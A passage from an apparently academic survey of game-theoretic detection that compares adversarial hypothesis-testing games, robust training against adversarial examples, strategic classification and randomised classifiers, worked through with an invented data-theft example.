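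Mohamed and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Adversarial Learning Game for Intrusion Detection in Quantum Key Distribution*, stay closer to the 2020 design. In quantum key distribution, two parties build a secret key from pulses of light, which an eavesdropper disturbs by measuring them. Some attacks exploit flaws in the equipment and barely change the error rate, so the detector also uses the timing of the pulses and other measurements. An alarm discards the current block of pulses. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of a separate set of harmless blocks trigger it, which amounts to φ = 1%. The defender's loss from a missed attack increases with how much the attack weakens the key, and plays much the same role as R(f) in the classification game.

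In each round, a search program looks for the most damaging attack the hardware allows, and the detector trains on it together with the attacks from earlier rounds. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, simple rules missed 14.7% of attacks over a 50 km link and ordinary anomaly detection missed 11.2%. Training against the search program reduced the miss rate to 7.0%, and adding further measurements and a model of changes over time reduced it to 4.8%. The median false-alarm rate on harmless links was 1.2%, slightly above the target. These results come from simulation, and the researchers expect the detector to be less sensitive if real equipment behaves differently.

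Mohamed and Al-Kuwari's training levelled off after about six rounds. Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, found that training did not level off in a simpler version of the problem. The eavesdropper measures only some of the pulses, which adds errors to those the line already produces. Measuring every pulse would make about 25% of the compared bits wrong, so measuring a fifth of them adds about five percentage points. The detector sets a threshold between 8% and 12% and stops the exchange when the error rate reaches it. In each round, Bagunu trained a new detector against the latest eavesdropper and then a new eavesdropper against that detector.

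The contest between eavesdropper and detector did not stabilize over 20 rounds. On a line with 3% natural errors, the detection rate for one type of eavesdropper had a standard deviation between rounds of 26.5 percentage points in the first ten rounds and 26.6 in the last ten. On a line with 1% natural errors, a newly trained eavesdropper escaped detection about 85% of the time. With 5% natural errors, the detector caught the eavesdropper more than 90% of the time, but so did the standard fixed threshold of 11%.

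Each of Bagunu's players responds only to the opponent's latest strategy, as the upload thief and the analyst did when they chased each other between large and medium files. Training on all earlier attacks or mixing old and new detectors makes such a chase less likely, and so can fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Response Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2025) uses fictitious play to train defenders of computer networks and tests the results on a replica of a real system.

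Much of the variation in Bagunu's experiment came from randomness in training rather than from the eavesdropper and detector adapting to each other. When Bagunu kept one detector fixed and trained five new eavesdroppers against it, differing only in the random numbers used in training, the detection rate averaged 79.7%, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points. A defender who tests a detector against one trained attacker may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its performance. Exploitability is the payoff of the best attacker, so the defender should train many attackers and judge the detector by the most successful one.

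## Decisions based on a series of observations

A thief who spreads a theft over many hours relies on the defender judging each hour separately, because a hundred hours that each look normal might look suspicious together. In another version of the game, the defender sees n events from one source and gives a single verdict on the whole series. The false-positive budget φ then limits the share of benign series that the detector flags. The attacker picks a probability distribution Q instead of a single event, and the n events are independent draws from Q.

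Suppose, with invented figures, that an unusual upload occurs in 10% of hours on an ordinary computer and 30% of hours on a computer that a thief is using. A detector that flags every computer with at least 18 unusual hours out of 100 has a false-positive rate of 1% and misses 0.2% of these thefts. A detector that judges each hour separately, with the same false-positive rate over 100 hours, can flag only one unusual hour in 1,000, so it catches about 3% of the thefts in that time. The defender has to wait about four days for the first detector's verdict. If the thief keeps the share of unusual hours down to 20%, that detector misses the theft 27% of the time.

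### How fast the errors shrink

Relative entropy measures how easily long series reveal the difference between two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(f) ln (P(f)/Q(f)).

It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result.

The Chernoff–Stein lemma concerns the best test within a fixed budget φ, which is the Neyman–Pearson test applied to the whole series. As n grows, its probability of missing an attack shrinks roughly like e^(−nD(P‖Q)), whatever the value of φ between 0 and 1. The rate D(P‖Q) is the error exponent. Benign users come first in the formula because an attack escapes when, by luck, a series from Q looks like a typical series from P, and D(P‖Q) measures how unlikely that is. For the two thieves, it is

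0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.116 nats per hour at 30%,

0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.037 nats per hour at 20%.

In the long run, each extra hour cuts the chance of missing the first thief by about 11% and the chance of missing the second by less than 4%. The defender therefore needs roughly three times as many observations against the subtler thief. To miss only 0.2% of thefts, the defender needs 100 hours at 30% and about 340 at 20%.

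The exponent is more useful for comparing attacks than for choosing n. For the 30% thief over 100 hours, e^(−0.116n) is about 0.001%, far below the actual 0.2%, because the lemma leaves out factors that matter less as the series grows.

### An attacker with a cheapest attack

In the game of Yasodharan and Loiseau, the attacker chooses Q from a given set. Its payoff is the probability that the series passes minus a penalty that depends on Q. In the Neyman–Pearson version, the defender minimises the probability of a miss within the budget φ. In the version they call Bayesian, the defender has no budget, and its objective includes a penalty for false alarms.

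The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker's cost does not benefit the defender. But the defender cannot affect this cost, just as the attacker cannot affect a penalty for false alarms, so Yasodharan and Loiseau can compute equilibria from an equivalent zero-sum game.

Both players have infinitely many options, so Yasodharan and Loiseau use a theorem by Glicksberg to prove that an equilibrium exists. The theorem requires continuous payoffs and compact sets of options (for these games, closed and bounded ones). A detector is a finite list of inspection probabilities, one for each possible series, and the set of these lists remains compact when the budget rules some of them out. A small change in Q slightly changes the probability of every series, so the attacker's payoff does not jump as it does with a fixed threshold when the thief picks an exact upload size.

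The theorem guarantees only a mixed equilibrium. In one example with a penalty for false alarms, benign events are unusual half the time. The attacker can choose any rate of unusual events from 70% to 90%, and its penalty is the distance from 80%. With 200 events, the best threshold against an 80% attacker is 133 unusual events. An attacker at 70% stays below that threshold about 12% of the time for a penalty of only 0.1, so the attacker switches to 70% and 133 is no longer the best threshold. With 250 events, the threshold is 166, the 70% attacker stays below it less than 10% of the time, and the numerical results suggest that neither player gains by changing strategy.

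Longer series therefore push the attacker towards Q*, the distribution it would choose if there were no detector. Suppose that, detection aside, the upload thief's payoff is 0.1 lower at a 20% rate than at a 30% rate, perhaps because the theft takes longer. With 100 hours of observations, the lower rate raises the chance of escape from 0.2% to 27%, which outweighs the loss. With 340 hours, it raises the chance to only 0.2%, too little to make up for the loss.

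This is why Yasodharan and Loiseau find that equilibrium errors in the Neyman–Pearson version fall at the rate D(P‖Q*). The errors cannot fall faster, because the attacker could always play Q*, and the lemma limits how well any test within the budget can do against it. They fall at least this fast because the attacker's mixture concentrates around Q* and the defender can flag every series whose frequencies are not close to P. In the example, the exponent is 0.116, even though the thief could choose the subtler attack, which has an exponent of 0.037.

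### When the cheapest attack sets the rate

The result requires Q* to be the only distribution with the lowest cost, and every distribution Q available to the attacker to be closer to Q* than to P, meaning D(Q‖Q*) < D(Q‖P). With P at 10% and Q* at 30%, this inequality holds when Q is above about 18.6%. A thief who can choose anywhere from 20% to 50% therefore meets the second condition, but one who can go down to 15% does not.

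The second condition matters most when false alarms are penalized. The cut-off in the defender's test against Q* is then near 18.6%, and a thief at 15% would usually pass the test however long the series. Yasodharan and Loiseau simulated such a case. Benign events were unusual 50% of the time and attackers' events between 60% and 90%, with the smallest penalty for the attacker at 90%. The error exponent was about 0.032 instead of the 0.111 the formula predicts, so each additional event reduced the error much less than expected.

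A fixed budget gives more protection. If there are only two kinds of event and attacks can only make the unusual kind more common, the same cut-off is best against every Q. In the upload example, the defender would set the cut-off at 18 hours out of 100 without knowing the thief's costs. As the series grows, the cut-off moves towards the benign rate of 10%, so it eventually catches the 15% thief as well. Yasodharan and Loiseau suspect a weaker condition would be enough with two kinds of event, but believe the full condition is necessary with more.

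I would not plan a real defence around the lowest-cost attack, because the attacker in the model has to attack. In the long run the attack will almost certainly fail, so the attacker picks the one with the lowest cost. If all attacks had the same cost, the attacker would choose the hardest one to detect, and the exponent in the example would be 0.037. A defender who does not know the costs should use that exponent.

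### Attackers who edit the series

An attacker may also be able to change a series after seeing it. In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) describe a source identification game in which the defender decides which of two sources produced a sequence, as when a forensic examiner tries to determine whether a certain camera took a photograph. The attacker alters a sequence from the second source, within a limit on total distortion, to pass for one from the first. The payoff is the probability that this works. In Barni and Tondi (2013), *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, the players know the sources only through samples.

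The defender in these games looks only at how often each kind of event occurs, and the false-positive rate must shrink exponentially, at a chosen rate λ, as the series grows. The best test then flags a series if the relative entropy between its observed frequencies and P exceeds λ. This test is a pure anomaly detector, so it requires no information about attacks. Because every successful attack in these games is worth the same, it wastes none of the false-positive budget, unlike the rarity detector in the upload game.

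Suppose the thief with a 30% rate of unusual hours can postpone uploads to turn unusual hours, up to 10% of all hours, into ordinary ones. The theft then passes as typical benign activity whenever at most 20% of hours are unusual before any postponement. The exponent falls from 0.116 to D(20%‖30%) ≈ 0.026. This is lower than the 0.037 for a thief who settles on a 20% rate in advance, because the thief who postpones uploads can respond to how the series turned out.

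### When the attacker can change benign data

The games so far assume that the attacker cannot affect benign events, so the false-positive rate depends only on P and the detector. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) drop this assumption in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*. Their attacker can alter sequences from both sources, up to a separate limit for each. For example, an attacker might plant one camera's fingerprint in another camera's picture, or flood an intrusion detector with synthetic traffic to make it raise false alarms.

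The false-positive rate now depends on the attacker too, so the budget may no longer restrict only the defender. Tondi and colleagues address this by requiring the detector to stay within the budget even under the worst alteration the attacker could make. This fixes the set of permitted detectors in advance and keeps the game zero-sum. The defender misses more attacks as a result, because the detector must accept as benign every series that the attacker could have made from a typical benign one. If the attacker can make 5% of a computer's ordinary hours look unusual, the detector has to tolerate computers with 15% unusual hours.

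The table shows the best exponent for missed attacks in the upload example, with the false-positive rate shrinking as slowly as the defender likes:

| Share of hours the attacker can alter in a theft | Share the attacker can alter on a benign computer | Error exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.116 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.006 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | 0 |

In the last two rows, no amount of observation makes both errors shrink exponentially. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the least alteration that turns one into the other. For example, the distance between a source with 10% unusual hours and one with 30% is 20% of all hours. Tondi and colleagues prove that the defender cannot tell two sources apart if the attacker's limits on altering attacks and benign data add up to at least this distance. The split between the two limits doesn't matter,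 provided the measure of distortion behaves like an ordinary distance.

They also found one attack that is asymptotically best against every detector of this type and for every pair of sources. The attacker picks at random among the kinds of alteration that the limit allows. The number of kinds grows only polynomially with n, so picking at random instead of picking the best kind does not affect the exponent. The difference can still be large in practice, since for 100 events of two kinds the proof guarantees only that the random attack succeeds at least 1/10,000 as often as the best one.

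### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed series wastes observations when the answer is clear early. In a sequential test, the detector decides after each observation whether to stop. For the thief whose hours are unusual 30% of the time, it can keep a running total that rises by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for every unusual hour and falls by about 0.25 for every ordinary one. If it flags the computer at +6.9 and clears it at −6.9, each kind of error has a probability of at most one in 1,000. On average, a verdict takes at most 52 hours for a thief and 62 for an ordinary user, while a fixed series would need about 140 hours for the same error rates.

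When a defender uses a fixed number of observations and wants misses and false alarms to become rarer at the same rate, both error exponents are 0.034. A sequential test with the same average number of observations raises both, to 0.116 for misses and 0.154 for false alarms.

*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this advantage holds even when the attacker adapts, choosing a distribution for each event after seeing all the earlier events. Benign events may also come from any distribution in a given set, so the defender needs to know only a range for benign behaviour. The detector keeps two running totals, one for each direction of relative entropy, and stops when either reaches its limit. In the long run, the attacker can do no better than always use the distribution hardest to tell from benign behaviour. If ordinary computers have between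 5% and 12% unusual hours and thieves between 20% and 50%, the exponent for misses is about 0.023, the same as for 12% against 20%.

The model assumes that a source is either benign or hostile from the first event. An intruder who takes over a computer halfway through a test therefore starts with the evidence of benign behavior that the computer's owner has built up.

Yasodharan and Loiseau left sequential tests for future work. Zhang and Zou have since extended Yasodharan and Loiseau's games to these tests, according to *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022).

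### Spammer or spy

Watching longer also gives an attacker more time to do harm. *A Network Security Classification Game* (Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio, 2012) uses the same two intruders as Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, a spammer and a spy. The spammer hits the file server by accident 10% of the time, and the spy chooses how often to attack the mail server as a disguise. The defender loses 1 each time the spy hits the file server and 10 for mistaking a spammer for a spy. If the defender mistakes the spy for a spammer, the spy can continue indefinitely.

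Suppose one intruder in 100 is a spy and the defender must fix the length of the watch in advance. If the defender expects the spy to attack the file server less than about 37% of the time, the defender does better not to watch and treats everyone as a spammer. The spy then attacks the file server every time. If the expected rate is about 37.5%, the defender watches for 17 periods. The spy's best response is to cut the rate to 27%, at which the defender would not watch, so neither side can settle on a pure strategy.

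If the defender can stop observing at any time, there is an equilibrium in which the spy attacks the file server 24.4% of the time. The defender classifies the intruder as a spammer when the probability of a spy falls below 0.7% and as a spy when it rises above 77.3%. Since the probability starts at 1%, two or three attacks on the mail server in a row are enough to clear an intruder, and a spy begins with three such attacks 43% of the time. If 10% of intruders are spies, the defender clears an intruder only after more than 20 attacks on the mail server in a row, and the spy attacks the file server 14.6% of the time.

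Bao and colleagues conclude that a fixed watch prevents a stable outcome, but they looked only for pure equilibria, and a defender could choose the length of the watch at random. Their results are numerical, and they found exceptions in both directions. Their spy also attacks at the same rate throughout and independently in each period. They justify the independence by proving that it minimises the relative entropy between spy and spammer for a given average rate.

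### Detectors with little memory

A detector that watches millions of sources may be able to store very little about each. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) studies a detector that has only S states and updates its state after each event by a fixed rule, which may be random. The detector runs forever, and its error is the fraction of time its verdict is wrong. This error falls exponentially as S grows, but for a fixed S, more observations cannot reduce it to zero.

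They build on a formula by Hellman and Cover for known distributions P and Q. The lowest possible error is

1 / (1 + √(γ^(S−1))),

where γ is the largest value of Q(f)/P(f) times the largest value of P(f)/Q(f). For the thief at 30%, γ is 3 × 9/7 ≈ 3.86, and ten states bring the error down to 0.23%. For the thief at 20%, γ is 2.25, and the same error takes 16 states, or four bits of memory. The subtler thief requires over three times as many observations in a long series but only 60% more states.

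The detector that achieves this is a counter that goes up one state on the strongest evidence of an attack, goes down one state on the strongest evidence of innocence, and rarely leaves the top or bottom state. Managoli and Prabhakaran let the attacker choose each event's distribution after seeing the past events and the counter's past states. There may then be no single kind of event that is reliable evidence, so their counter responds to some kinds only part of the time. In one example with three kinds, it always goes up on one and goes up on another with probability 1/3. They prove that a counter with S + 1 states does at least as well against this attacker as any detector with S states.

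The formula does not give the time the counter needs to reach a reliable decision. For the thief at 30%, the ten-state counter has to be about a million times less likely to leave its top state than its bottom state, because ordinary hours outnumber unusual ones even during a theft. A thief could finish long before such a counter reacted.

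## Comparison with the adversarial-example threat model

The upload thief may choose any event, but much of the research on attacks against neural networks assumes that the attacker is given a particular input, such as a photograph of a cat, and may change it only slightly. Changes too small for a person to notice can often make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, which includes a well-chosen upload. The paper notes that many researchers reserve the term for an input made by slightly changing one that the model would otherwise classify correctly. The usual threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do) follows this narrower use.

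### The robust-training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the defender's problem as

minimise, over the parameters θ, the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum runs over all permitted changes δ. Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each input, the attacker finds the permitted change that does the most damage. The defender then chooses the parameters that make this damage as small as possible on average. Ordinary training leaves out the maximum and uses the original inputs. For images, a common rule lets each pixel change by at most a small amount ε.

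If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the average worst-case loss is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, and the remaining share is the model's robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this version as a two-player zero-sum game, which closely resembles the games in the earlier sections in form.

However, the two problems take the average and the maximum in different places. In robust training, the attacker makes a separate choice for every input, and the score is the average over those inputs. In the budgeted game of Petrova and colleagues, the attacker makes one choice among all events, and the only average is the false-positive rate.

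### Six differences

| | Adversarial-example model | Budgeted game |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's starting point | A given input, drawn from the data | None: any event is available |
| Limit on the attacker | Distance from that input | The reward, which is low for most ordinary-looking events |
| Success | A wrong label | Passing without inspection, worth R(f) |
| Class attacked | Usually every class | Attacks only; benign events stay as they are |
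| Constraint on the defender | None beyond the aim of accuracy | False-positive rate of at most φ |
| Score | Robust accuracy | Exploitability |

Both models usually let the attacker see the classifier before acting, and if the classifier is random, both hide the outcome of the draw.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their starting point and by what limits their changes. At one end, the attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways nobody could detect. At the other, the attacker may submit anything. The upload thief is near the second end, since the thief can send any input that carries a certain payload. Spammers can be of either sort, since one may need to deliver a particular message while another only needs to get any advertisement through.

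Robust accuracy also counts every error equally, which suits a test set with similar numbers of cats and dogs. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm has a robust accuracy of 99.99%, because no change to an event can alter the detector's output. A defender could weight the classes differently, but would again have to decide how much a false alarm should count.

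### A robust detector that the thief can beat

Suppose that every recorded theft in the upload example was a 10 GB upload, and that the defender wants a detector that still works if the thief changes the size by up to 1 GB. Flagging every upload from 9 to 11 GB catches all of these thefts, with a false-positive rate of only 1%. But a thief who isn't limited to small changes to the recorded thefts uploads 5 GB undetected and gains 5.

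The optimum for a 1.5% budget misses 10 GB uploads 30% of the time yet holds the thief to 3. Robust accuracy ranks the two detectors the other way round:

| Detector | Recorded thefts caught after the worst change of up to 1 GB | Thief's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always flags 9 to 11 GB | 100% | 5 |
| Optimum of the budgeted game | 67% | 3 |

The 67% figure comes from applying the optimal formula, 1 − 3/R(f), to a 9 GB upload. A third of these uploads get through, so the thief's payoff is still 3. If the thief could send any amount, the first detector would do even worse, since an upload just under 9 GB would always pass.

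Allowing larger changes does not fix the robust detector. With a radius of 5 GB, it would also flag 5 GB uploads, but its false-positive rate would be 3%, twice the budget. Adding 5 GB thefts to the test data would lower its score, but the size of the drop would depend on how often thieves sent 5 GB in the past, and a thief who reads the detector can change how often that happens.

Petrova and colleagues consider robust optimisation adequate if the attacker wants only to avoid detection and has no other preference among events. Game theory becomes necessary when the attacker's incentives are more complicated. The upload game shows why a model of an attacker without preferences must restrict the attacker in some other way. If every event were worth 1, the condition (1 − c(f)) R(f) ≤ V would require inspecting every event with the same probability, 1 − V. With a budget of 1.5%, V would be 0.985,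 and the defender could do no better than inspect 1.5% of everything at random. The thief would copy an ordinary user. A limit on distance prevents this by requiring the attacker to stay close to an input that differs from benign ones.

### Where a starting point is essential

Image recognition fits the perturbation model better. If an attacker who wants the label "dog" could submit any picture, they could submit a photograph of a dog, and the classifier would label it correctly. The perturbation model gives the attacker a starting picture, which determines the correct label, and limits the changes so that this label stays correct. Image recognition also has no natural reward R(f) that would make one misclassified cat worth more to the attacker than another.

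The budgeted game would be hard to set up here even with a reward. It needs the benign distribution P, which is difficult to estimate when a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Robust training needs only labelled examples and a rule for which changes are small. Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that their best networks still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small photographs correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. These results show that researchers had something definite to measure with the robust-training objective.

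For security, a limit on perturbation size is often a poor substitute for the real constraints on an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who must evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The attacker has to start from footage of that match because viewers want to see it, but they will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, all of which change the pixels enormously. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want researchers who invoke security to name at least one realistic situation in which the rules they assume for attackers apply. They exempt earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from this criticism. Researchers may also study small perturbations for reasons other than security, such as to learn how well a model generalises.

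### Paying to modify an attack

Between a fixed radius and complete freedom lie models in which the attacker starts with a base attack x and pays to turn it into something else, z. If the attack is worth B when it passes, the attacker's payoff is

B (1 − c(z)) − k(x, z),

where k is the cost of the change. The spammer in the 2004 work of Dalvi and colleagues, who paid for each added word, fits this description. The perturbation model is the special case in which changes cost nothing up to a distance ε and are impossible beyond it.

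Suppose the thief has a 10 GB archive, worth 10 if it gets out, and can compress it to 5, 2 or 1 GB at a cost of 1 per gigabyte saved. An upload of size f then has a payoff of 10(1 − c(f)) − (10 − f). The detector that holds this to G with the fewest false positives is c(f) = max(0, (f − G)/10). With a budget of 1.5%, G is 1.9:

| Upload size | Inspected, old optimum | Inspected, new optimum | Thief's payoff, new optimum | Company's expected loss |
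|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 0% | 1% | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| 5 GB | 40% | 31% | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 GB | 70% | 81% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Against the old detector, this thief's expected payoff would have been 3. The new detector inspects 10 GB uploads more often because compression lowers the thief's payoff even if the upload is caught, which makes compressing the upload less attractive than stealing fewer files.

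In the last column, the company loses the whole archive however small the upload is, so, unlike in the original game, it cares which of three equally good options the thief takes. Inspecting 10 GB uploads very slightly less often gives the thief a reason to choose that size, and the company's expected loss then stays close to 1.9. This works only if the company commits to the detector.

### A distance limit and a false-positive limit together

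Farokhi (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, limits both the attacker's perturbations and the defender's false positives. Data points belong to a positive class, such as spam, or a negative class, such as genuine email. The attacker can alter only positive points, and the average squared size of the changes may not exceed ε. The defender uses a linear classifier and tries to catch as many positive points as possible while correctly classifying at least a share 1 − δ of negative points.

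In this game, δ is a false-positive budget like φ. The attacker's payoff is the share of positive points that pass and the defender's is the share caught, so the payoffs always add up to 1. This makes the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Every positive point that passes counts equally, as in the perturbation model.

Farokhi assumes that each class follows a normal distribution and that the attacker uses a linear rule, possibly with added noise. Each player's best response is then the solution to a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The algorithm alternates between the two players' problems. He tried it on artificial data and on public records of heart disease patients.

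An invented case with a single measurement shows how much depends on the restriction to linear rules. Benign values have mean 0, attacks have mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A budget of 1.5% puts the threshold at 2.17. The attacker may make changes with an average square of 1:

| Attacker's rule | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| Lower every value by 1 | 20% |
| Best linear rule | 26% |
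| Move only the values within about 2 of the threshold to just below it | 58% |

The best linear rule lowers values near the threshold more than those far above it. The last rule goes further and leaves attacks unchanged if hiding them would take a large change. Farokhi acknowledges that a linear attacker gives only a lower bound on what a more general one could do, and here that bound is less than half of the true figure. If each individual change were limited, as in robust training, the attacker could not concentrate effort in this way and could do no better than lower every value by 1.

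### Applicants who game a published rule

Strategic classification is the study of rules for people who can change how they appear. A bank publishes its lending rule, for example, and applicants adjust their figures to satisfy it. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, use the standard formulation, in which a person with features x moves to the z that maximises

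f(z) − c(x, z).

Here f(z) is 1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change (not an inspection probability). Approval is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, and a rejected applicant will make any change that secures approval at a cost below 2. The bank moves first and wants its decisions to be correct after everybody has responded.

Unlike the benign users in the upload game, the honest applicants in this model react too. All applicants want approval, and the bank doesn't mind if a deserving one games the rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) builds on this asymmetry, in which gaming harms the learner only when the applicant should have been rejected. It replaces costs with a graph of the moves each applicant can make, which is closer to a perturbation limit. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) also lets the decision-maker decline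 to decide. Optimal abstention never raises the decision-maker's loss, and it can deter gaming when the cost of gaming is high enough.

Geary and Gouk let the bank draw one of several rules at random for each decision. Applicants know the probabilities but not the draw. The best mixture can never be worse than the best single rule, because a single rule is a mixture with all the probability in one place. For a mixture of two equally likely rules, they identify three ways in which it can be better:

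- Dilution: an applicant finds it worthwhile to satisfy one rule but not both, and so gets approval only half the time.
- Deterrence: satisfying one rule costs, say, 1.5. That is worth paying if the rule is certain to apply, but in the mixture it buys only half of the benefit of 2, so the applicant stays honest.
- Settling: an applicant who already satisfies one rule would have to pay at least 1 to satisfy the other as well, and leaves things as they are.

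These effects also hold back deserving applicants, so a mixture helps only if enough of the people affected are undeserving. In one artificial example, a cluster of undeserving points lies between two clusters of deserving ones, and the error rate falls from 0.61 with the best single cut-off to 0.50 with a mixture. But half of the points are deserving, so rejecting everyone would also give 0.50. In a more convincing example, the deserving points form a ball and the undeserving ones form a ring around it, and a mixture lowers the error rate from 0.43 to 0.34.

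On three real datasets, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming costs were intermediate, and adding more trees made little further difference. The restriction to intermediate costs makes sense because applicants can satisfy both trees when costs are very low, and nobody games either tree when costs are very high.

Geary and Gouk also compared randomising with keeping a single rule secret. Secrecy could work better while applicants acted alone, but it lost this advantage once they pooled a few observations. Drawing a rule at random for each decision kept its advantage, for the same reason that drawing a threshold at random for each upload defeats a thief who tests the detector in the morning.

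Real applicants may not respond as the formula predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds three findings from psychology: people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overestimate small probabilities. A bank that expects perfectly rational gaming can therefore make two kinds of mistake. The first, which the paper calls over-defence, happens if the bank raises its income requirement from 40,000 to 45,000 because it expects applicants to exaggerate by 5,000, but many don't. It then turns away honest people who earn 42,000. The second, under-defence, happens when applicants go further than a rational person would and reach a region that the rule doesn't guard.

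The budgeted game is less vulnerable to both problems. The detector limits every event's payoff to V, so an irrational thief gets at most what a rational one would. Planning for a rational thief cannot push false positives above φ, because the model assumes that benign users don't respond to the detector. If benign users did respond, the false-positive rate would depend on their psychology as well.

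### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training solves the robust objective by alternately attacking the network and updating it. For each input in a batch, the program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered inputs and repeats the process.

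Like adversarial training, the detector training of Petrova and colleagues alternates between searching for the best attack and slightly adjusting the network. Both methods respond to the current network and keep no list of past opponents. But adversarial training finds one attack per input, while the detector trains against the single event that benefits the attacker most. Adversarial training also has no adjustable penalty on false positives to meet a budget, and it normally ends with one network, whereas Petrova and colleagues mix two.

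Petrova and colleagues object that adversarial training lacks clear theoretical foundations and cannot take the players' incentives into account. The objection about foundations seems too harsh for the version of Mądry and colleagues, because a small loss under the worst permitted change guarantees that no permitted change can do much harm. The objection about incentives is right for the standard objective, but a defender could multiply the loss by a reward and add a penalty for false positives. The resulting method would be very close to Petrova and colleagues' own.

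In both cases the guarantee depends on how well the search finds strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, without extreme outliers, which suggests that the attacks were about as strong as any that gradient methods could find, though isolated stronger ones could not be ruled out. A detector's measured exploitability has the same weakness, as narrow gaps in trained detectors have shown.

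### The case for random classifiers

The optimal upload detector randomises, and *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues that a random classifier also helps against small perturbations. It shows that the game has no equilibrium in which both sides use a fixed strategy, and that mixing can improve any fixed classifier. The method is to find the best attack on the classifier, train a second classifier against that attack and choose between the two at random.

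In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both players randomise. They proved that the order of moves then makes no difference to the value, so approximate equilibria always exist, and they gave algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers. Computing an equilibrium is still difficult for large datasets. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), some of the general algorithms that could handle the attacker's limited set of changes have to store every past strategy of both players.

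In several experiments, randomised ensembles, which pick one of several classifiers for each input, seemed to resist attacks significantly better than ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the usual attack for testing such ensembles can miss weaknesses, and designed one that finds them. Under the new attack, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than the ordinary networks. The reported advantage of a random classifier may therefore have come partly from a poor estimate of the attacker's best response. Dbouk and Shanbhag's follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), derives the conditions under which a randomised ensemble is useful and a method for training one.

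### When a single threshold is enough

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, explain how both sides can be right. Randomising helps if the defender can choose only among limited classifiers and the attacker cannot fool all of them with the same change. Their formula is

risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − average matching-penny gap.

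The gap at a given input is the probability that an attacker who knows which classifier was drawn can fool it with a permitted change, minus the highest probability of fooling it with a single change chosen without knowing the draw. The gap is named after matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. In one example with four data points, every straight-line boundary has a risk of at least 1/3, but choosing between two lines with equal probability reduces the risk to 1/4.

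If there are only two classes and the defender can use any classifier, randomising doesn't help. Let h(x) be the probability that a random classifier puts x in the positive class. For each cut-off α between 0 and 1, a fixed classifier can put x in that class whenever h(x) exceeds α. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the risk of the random classifier is at least the average risk of these fixed ones, so at least one of them must be as good as the random classifier.

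Hiding the cut-off α does not help the defender, because the attacker's best change is the same for every α. An attacker who wants an input to pass lowers h as far as the permitted region allows.

An anomaly detector also has two classes, but this result doesn't rule out random thresholds in the upload game, because the thief's best response there depends on the threshold. Seeing each draw from the optimal mixture raises the thief's payoff from 3 to 5.3. This difference of 2.3 is the upload game's counterpart to the matching-penny gap, and it exists because larger thefts are worth more but are also more likely to be caught.

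The false-positive budget is another reason to randomise. The fixed classifier in the proof has a total risk no higher than the randomised classifier's, but it may divide its errors between the classes differently. In the upload example, no fixed threshold gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1.5%.

### More than two classes

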